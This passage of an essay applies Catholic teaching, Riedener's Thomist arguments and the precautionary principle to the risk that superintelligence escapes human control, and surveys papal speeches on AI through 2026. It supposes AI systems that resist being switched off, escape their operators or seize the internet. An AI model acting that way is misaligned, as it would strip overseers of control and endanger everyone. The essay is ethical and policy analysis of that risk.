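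Anyone who relies on John Paul II's permission also has to accept his conditions. The executive would have to treat the race as temporary and work for balanced limits with outside verification. Her company would not meet these conditions if it lobbied against such limits while citing its rivals as the reason to hurry.

When the council said that disarmament should not be unilateral, it was thinking of governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens from attack. She might make a better case by citing this remark, which sounds like permission to keep going until everyone stops, but a company has no such duty, and declining to build something is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon that an enemy also has. The remark better supports a government that fears a rival state's AI programme, and Catholic teaching would then press that government to negotiate.

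### Possession, private companies and ordinary users

Francis's condemnation of possessing nuclear weapons applies to loss of control over AI better than any of the earlier steps do. An accident can happen whatever the owner intends, so a country that keeps warheads only for defence still exposes other people to the risk of a mistaken launch. A company that owned a superintelligence it couldn't reliably control would also put other people at risk, however good its intentions.

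The same judgment would be absurd, though, if applied to AI in general. Hundreds of millions of people use AI for tasks such as homework, and hospitals use it to read scans, while nuclear warheads have no such uses. A ban would have to distinguish dangerous AI systems from the rest. With uranium, inspectors can measure enrichment. Most power stations use fuel with a few per cent of the fissile isotope, and weapons usually need around ninety. The closest substitute in AI is the amount of computing power used to train a system, but this is a rough measure because better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same computers.

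AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. The academy's scientists visited heads of government to reach the people in charge of the bombs. Leo observes in the encyclical, as Levin quotes him, that private and often transnational parties now lead AI development and have more resources than many governments. A papal delegation on AI would therefore also have to visit several companies.

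This makes control easier in one way, because a government can refuse a licence to a company, whereas nobody could refuse one to the Soviet Union. But a company refused in one country may move its computers to another. John XXIII's reason for wanting a worldwide authority therefore applies to AI with little change, as does his insistence that the parties reduce their stockpiles together and check on one another.

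### A judgment on building superintelligence

The Church could address the use and possession of nuclear weapons separately, condemning indiscriminate use in 1965 and possession in 2017, because people who have built a bomb still decide whether to use it. If a superintelligence could take control from its operators, the decision to build it or switch it on might be the last one people were free to make. Rules for using it well would not cover that case, because they assume that its users are still in charge.

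A full parallel with the nuclear teaching would therefore need a judgment on building superintelligence as well as on using it. The nuclear case offers precedents for judging a weapon before anyone uses it. John XXIII worried about tests, and the American bishops supported halting production of new weapons systems. In 2001 the Holy See linked disarmament with an end to further development, and the 2017 treaty it ratified forbids members to develop nuclear weapons.

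Such a judgment would have to specify which systems it covered, in terms an inspector could check. It would also have to make clear whether engineers, investors and officials all share the responsibility, and whether building such a machine is always wrong or wrong only until its builders can show that they will keep control of it. The second rule would forbid a machine until its builders had met that condition, whereas John Paul II in 1982 allowed deterrence as long as governments were working to end it. The American bishops put the burden of proof on those who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited, and the Church could likewise put it on those who claim that they can control a superintelligence.

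There are two reasonable objections to going so far. First, a warhead offers only security, while a superintelligence might cure diseases, and patients would die during any delay. Second, the popes condemned weapons that had already destroyed two cities. A ban on building superintelligence would rest on forecasts about a machine nobody has made, and many of the people best qualified to judge those forecasts reject them. A conditional ban would partly answer the first objection, because it would end once builders had shown the machine was safe. The second is harder to answer, and the answer depends on how certain of the danger the Church thinks people must be before they have to refrain from something that could kill everyone.

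Leo has not made such a judgment. In his address he quoted Saint Paul's advice that each builder should "choose with care how to build" and explained that Paul does not fear the worksite but warns against building without solid foundations. Leo did not discuss whether there are machines that nobody should build.

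## Catholic moral reasoning about an uncertain danger of extinction

Catholic social teaching already has advice for people who must decide while experts disagree, though pollution and new crops prompted it. It appears in paragraph 469 of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006), the Vatican's handbook on the subject. When scientific data about a risk to health or the environment are contradictory or scarce, the paragraph recommends that authorities follow the precautionary principle. They should make provisional decisions and change them when new facts emerge. They should compare the foreseeable risks and benefits of every option, including doing nothing, and keep their precautions in proportion to those they take against other risks. They should also encourage research and make their decisions openly.

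Francis (2015) made the principle stricter in *Laudato Si'*. In paragraph 186 he quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Francis concludes that when objective information points to such damage, those in charge of a project should stop or change it even without "indisputable proof". He adds that this effectively reverses the burden of proof, so whoever proposes the project must show that it will not do serious harm.

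The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* says that the principle has no universally accepted definition. It associates stronger versions with a duty to act and a reversed burden of proof. The Rio wording is weak by that standard. It stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but lets a company carry on until the government acts. Under Francis's version, the company must stop or change its plans until it has evidence that they will not cause serious harm. As the National Catholic Reporter points out, he did not mean this as opposition to all innovation. A film plot would not count as the objective information he requires. But neither he nor the Pontifical Council specifies how much information is enough or how likely the damage must be.

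Catholics leave judgments about uncertain dangers to prudence, the virtue of recognising what is truly good in a particular situation and choosing the right means to it. The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (paragraphs 547 and 548) says a prudent person reflects and consults others, then judges, then acts. It distinguishes prudence from timidity and utilitarian calculation. A mayor who evacuates a town below a volcano before the geologists agree may be acting prudently, even though evacuating is expensive and the volcano may not erupt.

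### Why extinction is worse than a great many deaths

Francis also calls solidarity between generations a basic question of justice, because the world belongs to those who will follow us as well. This principle applies easily to harms that later generations would inherit, such as a poisoned lake. It is harder to apply to extinction, because no later generations would exist to be wronged, and a duty to treat them fairly does not obviously include a duty to ensure that they exist.

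Stefan Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) offers arguments that do not have this gap. Riedener, then a philosopher at the University of Zurich, starts from Thomas Aquinas and gives three reasons why it would be wrong for humanity to cause its own extinction.

Aquinas believed that people can learn part of God's plan from the inclinations God gave them, including the inclination to have and raise children. No individual has to have children, and some may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity destroyed itself, it would permanently fail in that duty and in everything else it exists to do.

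Riedener's next argument is about pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Proud people reach for powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and dies. In most scenarios of self-inflicted extinction, people fall victim to a technology they wrongly thought they could control. Finally, Aquinas held that human beings are the only bodily creatures made in God's image. A utilitarian sees only a difference of degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world with one contented lizard, but for Aquinas the second world has lost something that no number of lizards could replace.

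The usual secular argument depends much more on numbers. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living a good life of a hundred years. That makes 100 million billion future people. On a utilitarian view, raising the chance of this future by a millionth of a percentage point is as valuable as saving a billion lives for certain. None of Riedener's Thomist arguments depends on such a figure, because extinction would be just as complete a failure if only a few more generations would otherwise have lived.

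### Good intentions and due care

Probably no AI developer wants everyone dead, and intentions matter in Catholic ethics. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend, as when he kills an attacker to save his own life. A developer might say that she intends only to cure diseases.

Riedener replies that the doctrine does not permit everything done with good intentions. A professor who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time does wrong, even though he does not want to hit anyone. Whether someone may accept a foreseen harm depends on how good the intended result is, how bad the harm is, and whether there is a safer way to get the same result. Paragraph 2269 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, similarly forbids exposing anyone to mortal danger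 without a grave reason. It also blames people who cause a death without proportionate reasons, even unintentionally.

Aquinas is less helpful on small probabilities. He thought that consequences that follow from an action only rarely and by accident do not make it worse. Taken literally, this might excuse a 1 per cent risk of killing everybody. Riedener thinks this can't be right, since throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill someone below in only 5 per cent of cases. He points out that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability), and argues that people today would interpret the doctrine using that concept or something like it.

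This concedes a good deal to the utilitarians, but only in judging whether a risk is proportionate. A planner still may not add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the largest total. The Pontifical Council denies that the common good is simply the sum of individual goods, and paragraph 1753 of the Catechism rules out condemning an innocent person even to save the nation. Riedener draws the same line for extinction. A Thomist must not kill an innocent scientist even if doing so would make extinction less likely, though a utilitarian presumably ought to.

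He also classes the duty to avoid extinction as a duty not to do harm, rather than as a form of charity. Christians may put their neighbours first when they give to charity, but an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. Good works elsewhere cannot make up for such an act, so a laboratory that paid for hospitals would still have no right to gamble with everyone's lives.

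Riedener goes further and says that nobody may weigh this duty against duties to help others. This is hard to reconcile with his own test of proportion, which weighs the intended good of a risky act. The most sensible reading is that the project's own benefits, but not unrelated good deeds, count in judging whether the risk is reckless.

### One project at two levels of risk

Suppose a company has built a superintelligent medical system and wants to switch it on. If the system works, it will save a billion people over the next few decades. If it escapes control, it will kill all eight billion people alive. The company puts the chance of escape at 1 per cent, and an outside panel puts it at 20 per cent. The panel's estimate is close to the result of an informal poll, cited by Riedener, in which risk experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 19 per cent.

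Suppose the company decides by expected value and counts only people alive now. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the system would on average save 990 million lives and end 80 million, so by this reasoning the company should switch it on. At 20 per cent it would save 800 million and end 1.6 billion, so the company should not. The expected numbers of lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of about 11 per cent.

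The result depends on the number of future people, and pessimism about the future can make extinction look like a smaller loss. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it can expect only about four more centuries. At ten billion people per century, extinction now would prevent some 40 billion future lives, a tiny fraction of Riedener's figure.

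| Who counts | At a 1 per cent risk | At a 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 990 million lives saved, 80 million lost: switch it on | 800 million saved, 1.6 billion lost: stop |
| Those people and 40 billion future people | 990 million saved, 480 million lost: switch it on | 800 million saved, 9.6 billion lost: stop |
| Those people and 100 million billion future people | 990 million saved, 1 million billion lost: stop | 800 million saved, 20 million billion lost: stop |

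A Catholic who follows Francis and Riedener would say no at 20 per cent, which matches every row of the table. The harm is out of proportion to the benefit, and there are safer ways to look for cures, such as testing the system for longer or building less powerful systems.

At 1 per cent the same Catholic would probably still say no. If the company's estimate rests on real evidence, such as tests in which the system resisted being switched off, then there is objective information that irreversible damage may result. The company then has to show that the system is safe, and admitting a 1 per cent chance that it will kill everyone does the opposite. In Catholic reasoning, unlike in the first two rows, saving a billion people can't make up for exposing eight billion others to death when a safer course is available. This answer also doesn't depend on the 100 million billion future people in the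 third row.

Patients will die while the project is stopped. The Catechism also forbids refusing help to people in danger, so a Catholic who stops the project has a duty to look hard for another way to treat those patients.

The two methods differ more sharply if the system would also protect humanity from other dangers. Suppose pandemics and asteroids carry a 3 per cent risk of extinction, which the system would remove completely. Switching it on at a 1 per cent risk then raises humanity's chance of survival from 97 to 99 per cent. With 100 million billion future people at stake, switching it on now has a much higher expected value than leaving it off, the reverse of the result in the table. A Catholic would first ask whether vaccines and telescopes could reduce the same risks more safely. But if an asteroid were due next year and nothing else could deflect it, using the system would be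 necessary, and even a 20 per cent risk from it would be proportionate, so the two methods would agree again.

A defender of expected value can fairly object that the Catholic method still relies on a numerical threshold. Almost everything carries some minute risk, and nobody would stop a cure for cancer over a one in a trillion chance of disaster. The answer changes somewhere between one in a trillion and one in a hundred, and prudence doesn't determine where. Repeated risks also add up. If a hundred companies each took a separate 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that growing risks of this kind are unsustainable, because people will either learn to reduce them or eventually suffer a disaster.

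### Providence and the promised end of history

Some Catholics may think that calculations about the risk of extinction are irrelevant because God will not let humanity destroy itself. They can find support in the Catechism, which teaches that God's care extends from the smallest things to the great events of history (paragraph 303), that only the Father determines when the Last Judgment will come (paragraph 1040), and that the Church is indestructible (paragraph 869). The Creed also says that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, which presumably means that some people will still be alive.

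Other paragraphs make this difficult to rely on. According to paragraphs 306 and 307, God carries out his plan partly through human beings, who are free and responsible for the earth. Paragraph 311 adds that he permits moral evil because he respects their freedom, and paragraph 314 says that the ways of his providence are often unknown to us.

Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. Christians believe that God governs what happens on the roads, but they are supposed to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Belief in providence may console them about what they can't prevent, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. Riedener also argues that if God has allowed all the misery of history so far, it must at least be possible that he would allow extinction.

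Riedener also considers God's promise to Noah that a flood will never again destroy all life. The promise covers only floods, and according to paragraph 71 of the Catechism, the covenant with Noah remains in force as long as the world lasts, which leaves open how long that will be. Riedener also cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens vanish, and suggests that the Bible treats human self-destruction as possible. This is one of his weaker points, because in that chapter fire from heaven destroys the armies before they can destroy anyone else. But according to paragraph 677 of the Catechism, the kingdom of God will come through God's victory over a final outbreak of evil, not through human progress.

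The line in the Creed is harder to answer, but a few hundred survivors in a shelter would fulfil it, and so would Christ's return during the disaster. Even a Catholic who is certain that humanity cannot die out therefore has no guarantee that the other eight billion people will survive, and it remains wrong to expose them to death without a grave reason. Certainty that humanity will survive would weaken the secular argument more, because that argument rests mainly on the difference between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying.

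Paragraph 2119 of the Catechism calls it "tempting God" to count on him to prevent the consequences of one's own recklessness, and gives the example of the devil urging Jesus to throw himself off the Temple. An AI developer who relied on providence to prevent a disaster would be risking everyone's life, while Jesus would have risked only his own.

### What the AI texts leave out

None of the Vatican's texts on AI fully applies this reasoning to superintelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* calls for serious attention to the danger but ranks misuse ahead of it. It also advises responding as the effects of AI become clearer, which almost reverses Francis's principle that people must act before the proof is complete. The International Theological Commission quotes Hans Jonas's rule against destroying the possibility of future human life, but uses it to criticise transhumanism. Leo XIV's encyclical, as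 Levin noted, never explicitly mentions AGI or catastrophic risk.

Riedener sets aside cases in which another form of intelligence replaces humanity, and asks whether the universe might even become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason took our place. The Vatican in effect answers this question in *Antiqua et Nova*, which holds that even an AGI's intelligence would be only functional. If that is true, machines that outlived us would not bear God's image, and our extinction would be as great a loss as if they had died with us.

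If a pope did put these pieces together, the most important change would be that companies would have to show that superintelligence wouldn't escape control. People who fear it would still need objective information that it might, but not proof that it would. Companies could hardly rule out an escape by systems whose behaviour they barely understand, so in practice this would mean a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would be provisional, since the Pontifical Council wants such decisions to change with the facts. Governments would have to support research into control, and companies could not keep their test results secret.

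Such a teaching would also have to settle who carries the duty. Riedener writes about humanity as a collective and deliberately leaves aside what any individual must do. If a company stopped, a less careful rival might finish the machine, and its directors could raise this point by citing the Pontifical Council's instruction to compare every option, including doing nothing. But under Catholic ethics, people may not normally do wrong on the grounds that someone else otherwise will.

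## Present harms and possible catastrophe in papal speeches

No pope has given a speech that applies this reasoning to superintelligence. But popes talk about AI far more often than they publish encyclicals about it, and their speeches show which dangers are on their minds from month to month. Four questions help compare the speeches fairly: which harms did the pope name, did they include extinction or loss of control, to whom did he attribute the claim, and what did he want people to do?

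### Francis's peace message and his G7 address

In his peace message for 1 January 2024, the earliest of these texts and one of the bluntest, Francis warned of a risk to "our survival" without attributing the warning to any expert. But he was writing about technology as a whole, and the dangers he linked to AI were mostly smaller. *Pope Leo calls for an ethical AI framework* (Duffy and Lamb, 2025) mentions weapons, surveillance, election interference and inequality, along with Francis's fear of a "technological dictatorship". The use of AI in weapons alarmed Francis most, according to The Independent's *Pope Leo XIV speaks out against AI*. He asked for a binding international treaty.

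Six months later Francis told the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons. He also warned against a future in which people can't decide about their own lives because they depend on the choices of machines. This is a kind of loss of control in which people give the control away. A judge who always follows a program's advice about which prisoners to release has lost control this way, even though the program never resists anyone. Francis didn't talk about extinction at the summit.

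### Leo in 2025

Leo's main speeches on AI in 2025 were about people's work, minds and dignity. Two days after his election he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour", as The Independent reported. In June he sent a message to a conference in Rome whose guests included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Duffy and Lamb quote his worry about children's "intellectual and neurological development", and his fear that people might misuse AI for selfish gain or "to foment conflict and aggression". He wanted companies to adopt an ethical criterion that covers people's material, intellectual and spiritual well-being.

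Leo wrote two more messages that November. In one, he told people who build AI systems that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity", according to Catholic News Agency (2025). In the other, to a medical congress, he mentioned the "destructive potential of technology" in the service of "antihuman ideologies". Catholic World Report used the last phrase in its headline, *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could fuel ‘antihuman ideologies’ in medicine* (2025). Leo was writing about misuse, meaning medicine and research that serve bad ideas, though out of context the phrase could pass for a warning about extinction.

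In December he asked how to prevent AI from serving only "to accumulate wealth and power in the hands of a few". In the same speech, printed in English in ZENIT's *How can we ensure that the development of artificial intelligence truly serves* (2025), he complained about "the paralyzing idea that its development follows an inevitable path", which he thought was eroding people's confidence that they could guide the technology. This has some bearing on loss of control, although he didn't make the connection. A government that believes nobody can steer the AI industry won't try to stop a reckless laboratory, though even a government that steers the industry well could see one laboratory lose control of a machine.

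### From the encyclical to the end of August 2026

The day before he signed the encyclical, Leo visited La Sapienza, a university in Rome, and called for more oversight of military AI so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026). Eleven days after the visit, Leo XIV (2026) presented the encyclical and his call to "disarm" AI. He quoted Saint Paul's advice, "Let us not sleep as others do", but didn't say that AI might kill everyone.

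Control came up more often over the summer. In July Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, signed a message on Leo's behalf telling the AI for Good summit that the encyclical had come partly from troubling accounts of misuse and from "the loss of human agency in critical areas", as Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) reports. On 21 August Leo XIV (2026), in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, addressed politicians whose meeting had the word "Control" in its title. He asked them for legal control over companies, through firm laws and independent oversight. Gioino quotes his objection to algorithms that "decide who is seen, and who remains invisible", and his fear that poorer countries will come to depend on richer ones for the technology.

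Pope Leo XIV raised loss of control more directly in a speech that TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* quoted around the end of August. He said the speed of innovation makes people ask whether they will be able to control these machines in future, and whether man risks becoming the victim of his own inventions. He didn't attribute the worry to experts, but he put it as a question and then turned to the existing problem of people entrusting decisions about human life to machines. Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines* seems to cover the same speech. It reports that he asked for an ethical framework and was concerned that governments are struggling to oversee the companies that own the technology. His question about control may have been partly rhetorical, but it shows that he was thinking about the issue a month before reporters asked him about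 catastrophe.

### Two prepared speeches in late September

On 24 September Leo spoke to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose statement on nuclear war John Paul II had once sent to the UN. *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with his hopes that AI will improve medicine, food and energy systems, then lists its risks. People can use AI for surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. "Sophisticated cyber capabilities" and autonomous weapons may bring "new dangers to security and international peace" if developed or deployed without adequate safeguards and human oversight. AI also needs enormous amounts of energy and water. Leo cited paragraphs of the encyclical for each risk, so the list added nothing new to his teaching.

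Leo's remark about cyber capabilities comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it covers developing them as well as deploying them. An AI system that can break into other people's computers may be dangerous before anyone decides to deploy it, though Leo didn't discuss this.

The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) made the speech sound far more alarming than it was. Leo didn't mention an apocalypse or human extinction when he described the risks of AI. He spoke most forcefully about disaster when discussing climate change, saying that people can't respond "only after disaster has already struck" and need to move from emergency response to prevention. The same reasoning would apply to losing control of AI, and Leo did ask scientists more generally to consider the consequences of technological choices "from the outset".

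The next day, at the Élysée Palace, the French president's residence in Paris, Leo XIV warned against "losing our humanity amid a paradise of machines" and called for education in ethical discernment (Channel NewsAsia, *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'*). He then spoke for about half an hour at UNESCO, his first speech to an international organisation (Aleteia, *À l’Unesco, Léon XIV défend la dignité de la vie humaine*, 2026). He invited his audience to see UNESCO as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future (Leo XIV, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, 2026).

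Infostart's *XIV. Leó pápa* (2026) reports Pope Leo XIV's observation that people have named certain systems after the human capacity to think, while human thoughts and relationships are at risk of dehumanisation. He also thought AI was worsening the spread of false information. Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* quotes his complaint that society measures lives by their efficiency and discards those it no longer considers productive. *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) treats this complaint as the main point of the speech. Leo asked for a shared ethics, protection for children, education and cooperation among nations. Neither Infostart nor Veja reports any mention of extinction or of machines that escape control.

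The word "humanity" in these speeches is easy to misread because it can mean either the human species or the qualities that make people human. Leo meant those qualities at the Élysée, as he usually did in his prepared speeches. A person who lets a screen make every decision may lose them and still live a long life, while a machine could kill everyone without first changing anyone's character. A headline about AI threatening humanity could refer to either danger.

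### The press conference on the flight home

On 28 September, on the plane from Metz to Rome, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent catastrophic risks to humanity, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. AGI's *Il Papa* (2026), which relies on Vatican News, adds that the reporter also asked whether AI could wipe out humanity. In both accounts it was the reporter who brought up catastrophe.

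The subject was hard to avoid that week. President Trump had just met President Xi of China in Washington. The New Indian Express' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that Trump had dined with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the night before the flight. Amodei had warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet.

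Leo denied being in "panic mode" and added, "I sleep at night", a calmer note than Saint Paul's in May. But he said the experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously, and he rejected the accusation that they were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. He gave no estimate of his own and didn't explain how AI might cause a catastrophe.

Pope Leo's most direct words were about the Vatican's own AI commission, which he said is looking for ways to ensure that AI never gets to the point of "destroying humanity or removing humanity from the conversation", as Boston 25 News quotes him. Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* has slightly different wording with the same meaning, that AI "could destroy humanity". Here "humanity" clearly means the species.

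"Removing humanity from the conversation" is vaguer. He may have meant only that the public should have a say in how companies develop AI. Or he may have meant a world in which machines make all the important decisions and people can't reverse them, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The phrase is only half a sentence, spoken at the end of a four-day trip, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

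Leo also spoke about containing AI systems. The Italian news agency AGI quotes him as saying he had read that day that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia claimed to have found a way to put limits into AI, so that systems don't leave their assigned units and cause damage. In AGI's version, Leo complained that the same man says there should be no limits and no government regulation. Angelus News prints almost the opposite, that "no one" says there should be no limits. AGI's version is more plausible, because Boston 25 News also reports that Leo pointed out Nvidia's past resistance to regulation.

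Leo mainly asked political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to discuss together what is already happening and what might happen later, and he was "relatively optimistic" that they could find solutions. His remarks contained the strongest language about danger in any of these speeches but proposed one of the mildest remedies. He also made them in the setting with the least doctrinal authority, although the Holy See's *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026) places the transcript among his speeches on the Vatican website.

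### Five considerations for AI researchers

A month later, on 30 October, Leo received about twenty participants in a meeting on the future of AI that the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute had organised. This time he had a prepared text, and Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists its five considerations.

Leo XIV began by saying, much as he had in December 2025, that the future of AI is "not pre-determined". He said people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes refuse them, and he rejected the idea of development as a race to win. According to In Terris' *IA, il monito di Leone XIV*, he would rather have a reliable system that serves people than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

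That comparison may be the most useful thing Leo has said for anyone worried about superintelligence. Suppose a group of hospitals can choose between a system that reads scans and stops when told to, and a much more capable one that might discover new drugs but that its engineers can't predict. Leo would advise taking the first. But he expressed only a preference, and didn't say that building the second would be wrong. His advice also wouldn't settle the choice if the company selling the second system sincerely believed that it was reliable too.

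Leo's next three considerations are about responsibility, force and fairness. He said machines are "tools, not persons", and giving them legal personhood could leave people harmed by them facing "a faceless entity". He also said people must not delegate certain decisions to machines, and gave the examples of a target list and a border control database, which can reduce a person to "a mere data point". He again asked people to "disarm" AI and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to act on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as Mediafax reports. Finally, he said the technology should serve the common good and not just a privileged minority.

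In his fifth consideration, Leo said that the ethical principles are already largely known but the institutions to apply them, above all international ones, are missing. He called this the most urgent challenge, and Aleteia (2026) also reports that he particularly stressed the need for international regulation. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that others can examine and challenge "decisions concerning the development and use of AI" (quoted by AP).

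The word "development" matters because an institution that could examine only the use of AI would act too late if a machine escaped control during training. Examining development might let it stop a dangerous project before it began. Leo also wanted remedies for any harm. He didn't distinguish between harms that remedies could help with, such as a border database wrongly flagging a traveller, and extinction, after which they would be useless.

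Leo doesn't mention extinction in the reports by Catholic Culture, AP and Mediafax. According to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell did warn at the meeting that everyone on Earth could die if companies succeed in building superhuman machines.

### Who said 20 per cent

Leo met winners of the Nobel Peace Prize at the Vatican on 2 December, at the start of a three-day summit in Rome on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026) covers the meeting and also mentions an "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity". The agency's summary for search engines gives the figure under a headline about the pope without naming a speaker, so anyone who saw only that could easily think Leo had said it.

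The speaker was Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1910. He gave the figure at a press conference on 1 December, the day before the papal audience, and attributed it to "some experts". The report doesn't include their names or how they arrived at the figure.

The number means little without that information. "Up to" suggests that 20 per cent is the top of a range, and other experts may have given much lower estimates. It is also unclear by when the disaster would happen and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The informal poll that Riedener cited gave a similar figure, but for extinction from any cause, so it can't confirm this one.

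Gerson mainly feared that as nuclear powers bring AI into their armed forces, miscalculations could lead to "genocidal or ‘omnicidal’ nuclear attacks". He also thought that small states and groups with access to AI might cause catastrophes. A machine with its own goals wasn't his main worry, either. An estimate of the risk from superintelligence would need a separate argument.

Leo's own words to the laureates were gentler. He encouraged them to keep working so that AI might become "an instrument of peace", and hoped that technological progress would not become a tool of "division, domination, or violence". He also spoke of safeguarding the grandeur of humanity "for generations to come", but this phrase assumes humanity will survive and isn't a warning of extinction. OSV News quotes nothing from him about the probability of extinction.

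### The speeches compared

| Date and occasion | Harms named | Extinction or loss of control | Whose claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024, Francis's peace message | Weapons, surveillance, election interference, inequality | Risk to "our survival" from technology in general | His own | Binding treaty |
| 14 June 2024, Francis to the G7 | Machines that kill; dependence on machines' choices | People giving up control; not extinction | His own | Ban on autonomous weapons, human control |
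| June 2025, Leo to a conference with AI companies | Selfish misuse, conflict, harm to children's development | None reported | | Ethical criterion for companies |
| 5 December 2025, Leo to a conference on AI | Concentrated wealth and power, harm to the young | None reported | | Joint action by politics, business, education and others |
| 25 May 2026, Leo presenting the encyclical | Domination, exclusion, death | Neither by name | | "Disarm" AI |
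| Late August 2026, Leo's speech on digital technology | Machines deciding about human life, private power | Loss of control, as a question | His own | Ethical framework |
| 24 September 2026, Leo to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences | Surveillance, discrimination, cyber capabilities, weapons, energy use | Neither by name | | Safeguards, human oversight, wise government |
| 25 September 2026, Leo at UNESCO | Dehumanisation, false information, exploitation of children | None reported | | Shared ethics, education, cooperation among nations |
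| 28 September 2026, Leo to reporters | AI "destroying humanity" or removing it "from the conversation" | Extinction, and perhaps loss of control | Experts, whose concerns he takes seriously | Discussion among leaders, companies and social groups |
| 30 October 2026, Leo to AI researchers | Evaded responsibility, automated targeting, benefits for a few | Systems with uncontrollable consequences; extinction not reported | His own | International institutions, ban on autonomous weapons |
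| 2 December 2026, Leo to Nobel laureates | Division, domination, violence | None reported from Leo | Gerson cited unnamed experts the day before | Continued work by the laureates |

### Doctrine, emphasis or occasion

The table does not show a steady rise in alarm. Francis mentioned human survival in a formal message at the start, and Leo's prepared speeches from autumn 2026 are more restrained than his answer on the plane.

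None of this changes doctrine. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued with Francis's approval in January 2025, had already called for serious attention to the danger of extinction. Leo's answer to the reporter made much the same point and added a defence of the experts' honesty. He left out the note's claim that misuse is the more pressing concern, but he was speaking off the cuff, so the omission should not be read as a correction of the note. Christopher Hale, who runs the newsletter Letters from Leo, told Gioino that popes often reveal different parts of an encyclical over the following weeks and months. He was describing the August address to legislators, but the references in the speech to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences fit that description even better.

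Leo's emphasis has shifted somewhat. In 2025 he worried mostly about children, work and the concentration of power. By the summer of 2026 he was also asking whether people could control the machines, and in October he cited uncontrollable consequences as a reason to prefer less powerful systems. Benanti, the Vatican's AI adviser, insisted that recent calls for a slowdown had not caught the Vatican unprepared. "This is not happening on day zero for the Holy See", he told Reuters in remarks that The News International reprints. That is true of AI in general, but Leo's speeches before 2026 gave little attention to controlling the machines.

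Leo spoke of "destroying humanity" mainly because a reporter raised the subject on the flight home on Monday. He can hardly have changed his mind about extinction since Friday, when he chose his own subject at UNESCO. The October meeting complicates this explanation, because he had an excellent opportunity to bring up extinction with an audience of AI researchers and apparently chose not to. He may take the danger seriously but not yet want to assert it in a prepared text. Or he may consider institutions more useful to discuss, since they would be needed whichever experts turn out to be right.

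The pope's remark on the plane strongly suggests that he doesn't regard extinction as a fantasy, but it is poor evidence of what the Church teaches. Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova* is a better source for a Catholic who wants to cite the Church on the subject.

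## Efforts to persuade the Vatican to address superintelligence

Technology executives were visiting the Vatican years before anyone went there to warn about superintelligence. The AI safety campaigners who followed had fewer contacts and wanted the Church to take a position on a technology that did not yet exist. By the end of October 2026, some of them had addressed the Vatican's AI commission and met the pope, but it is unclear whether they changed anything he teaches.

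### The companies

The Wall Street Journal spoke to nearly 30 executives, clergymen and outside advisers about these contacts in 2025, and its account appears in Fox Business' *Pope Leo*. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google were among the Vatican's guests in 2016. Francis told Schmidt he could use help with a YouTube channel for young people. Google sent a team for several weeks, but the slow bureaucracy frustrated the team and the channel never appeared.

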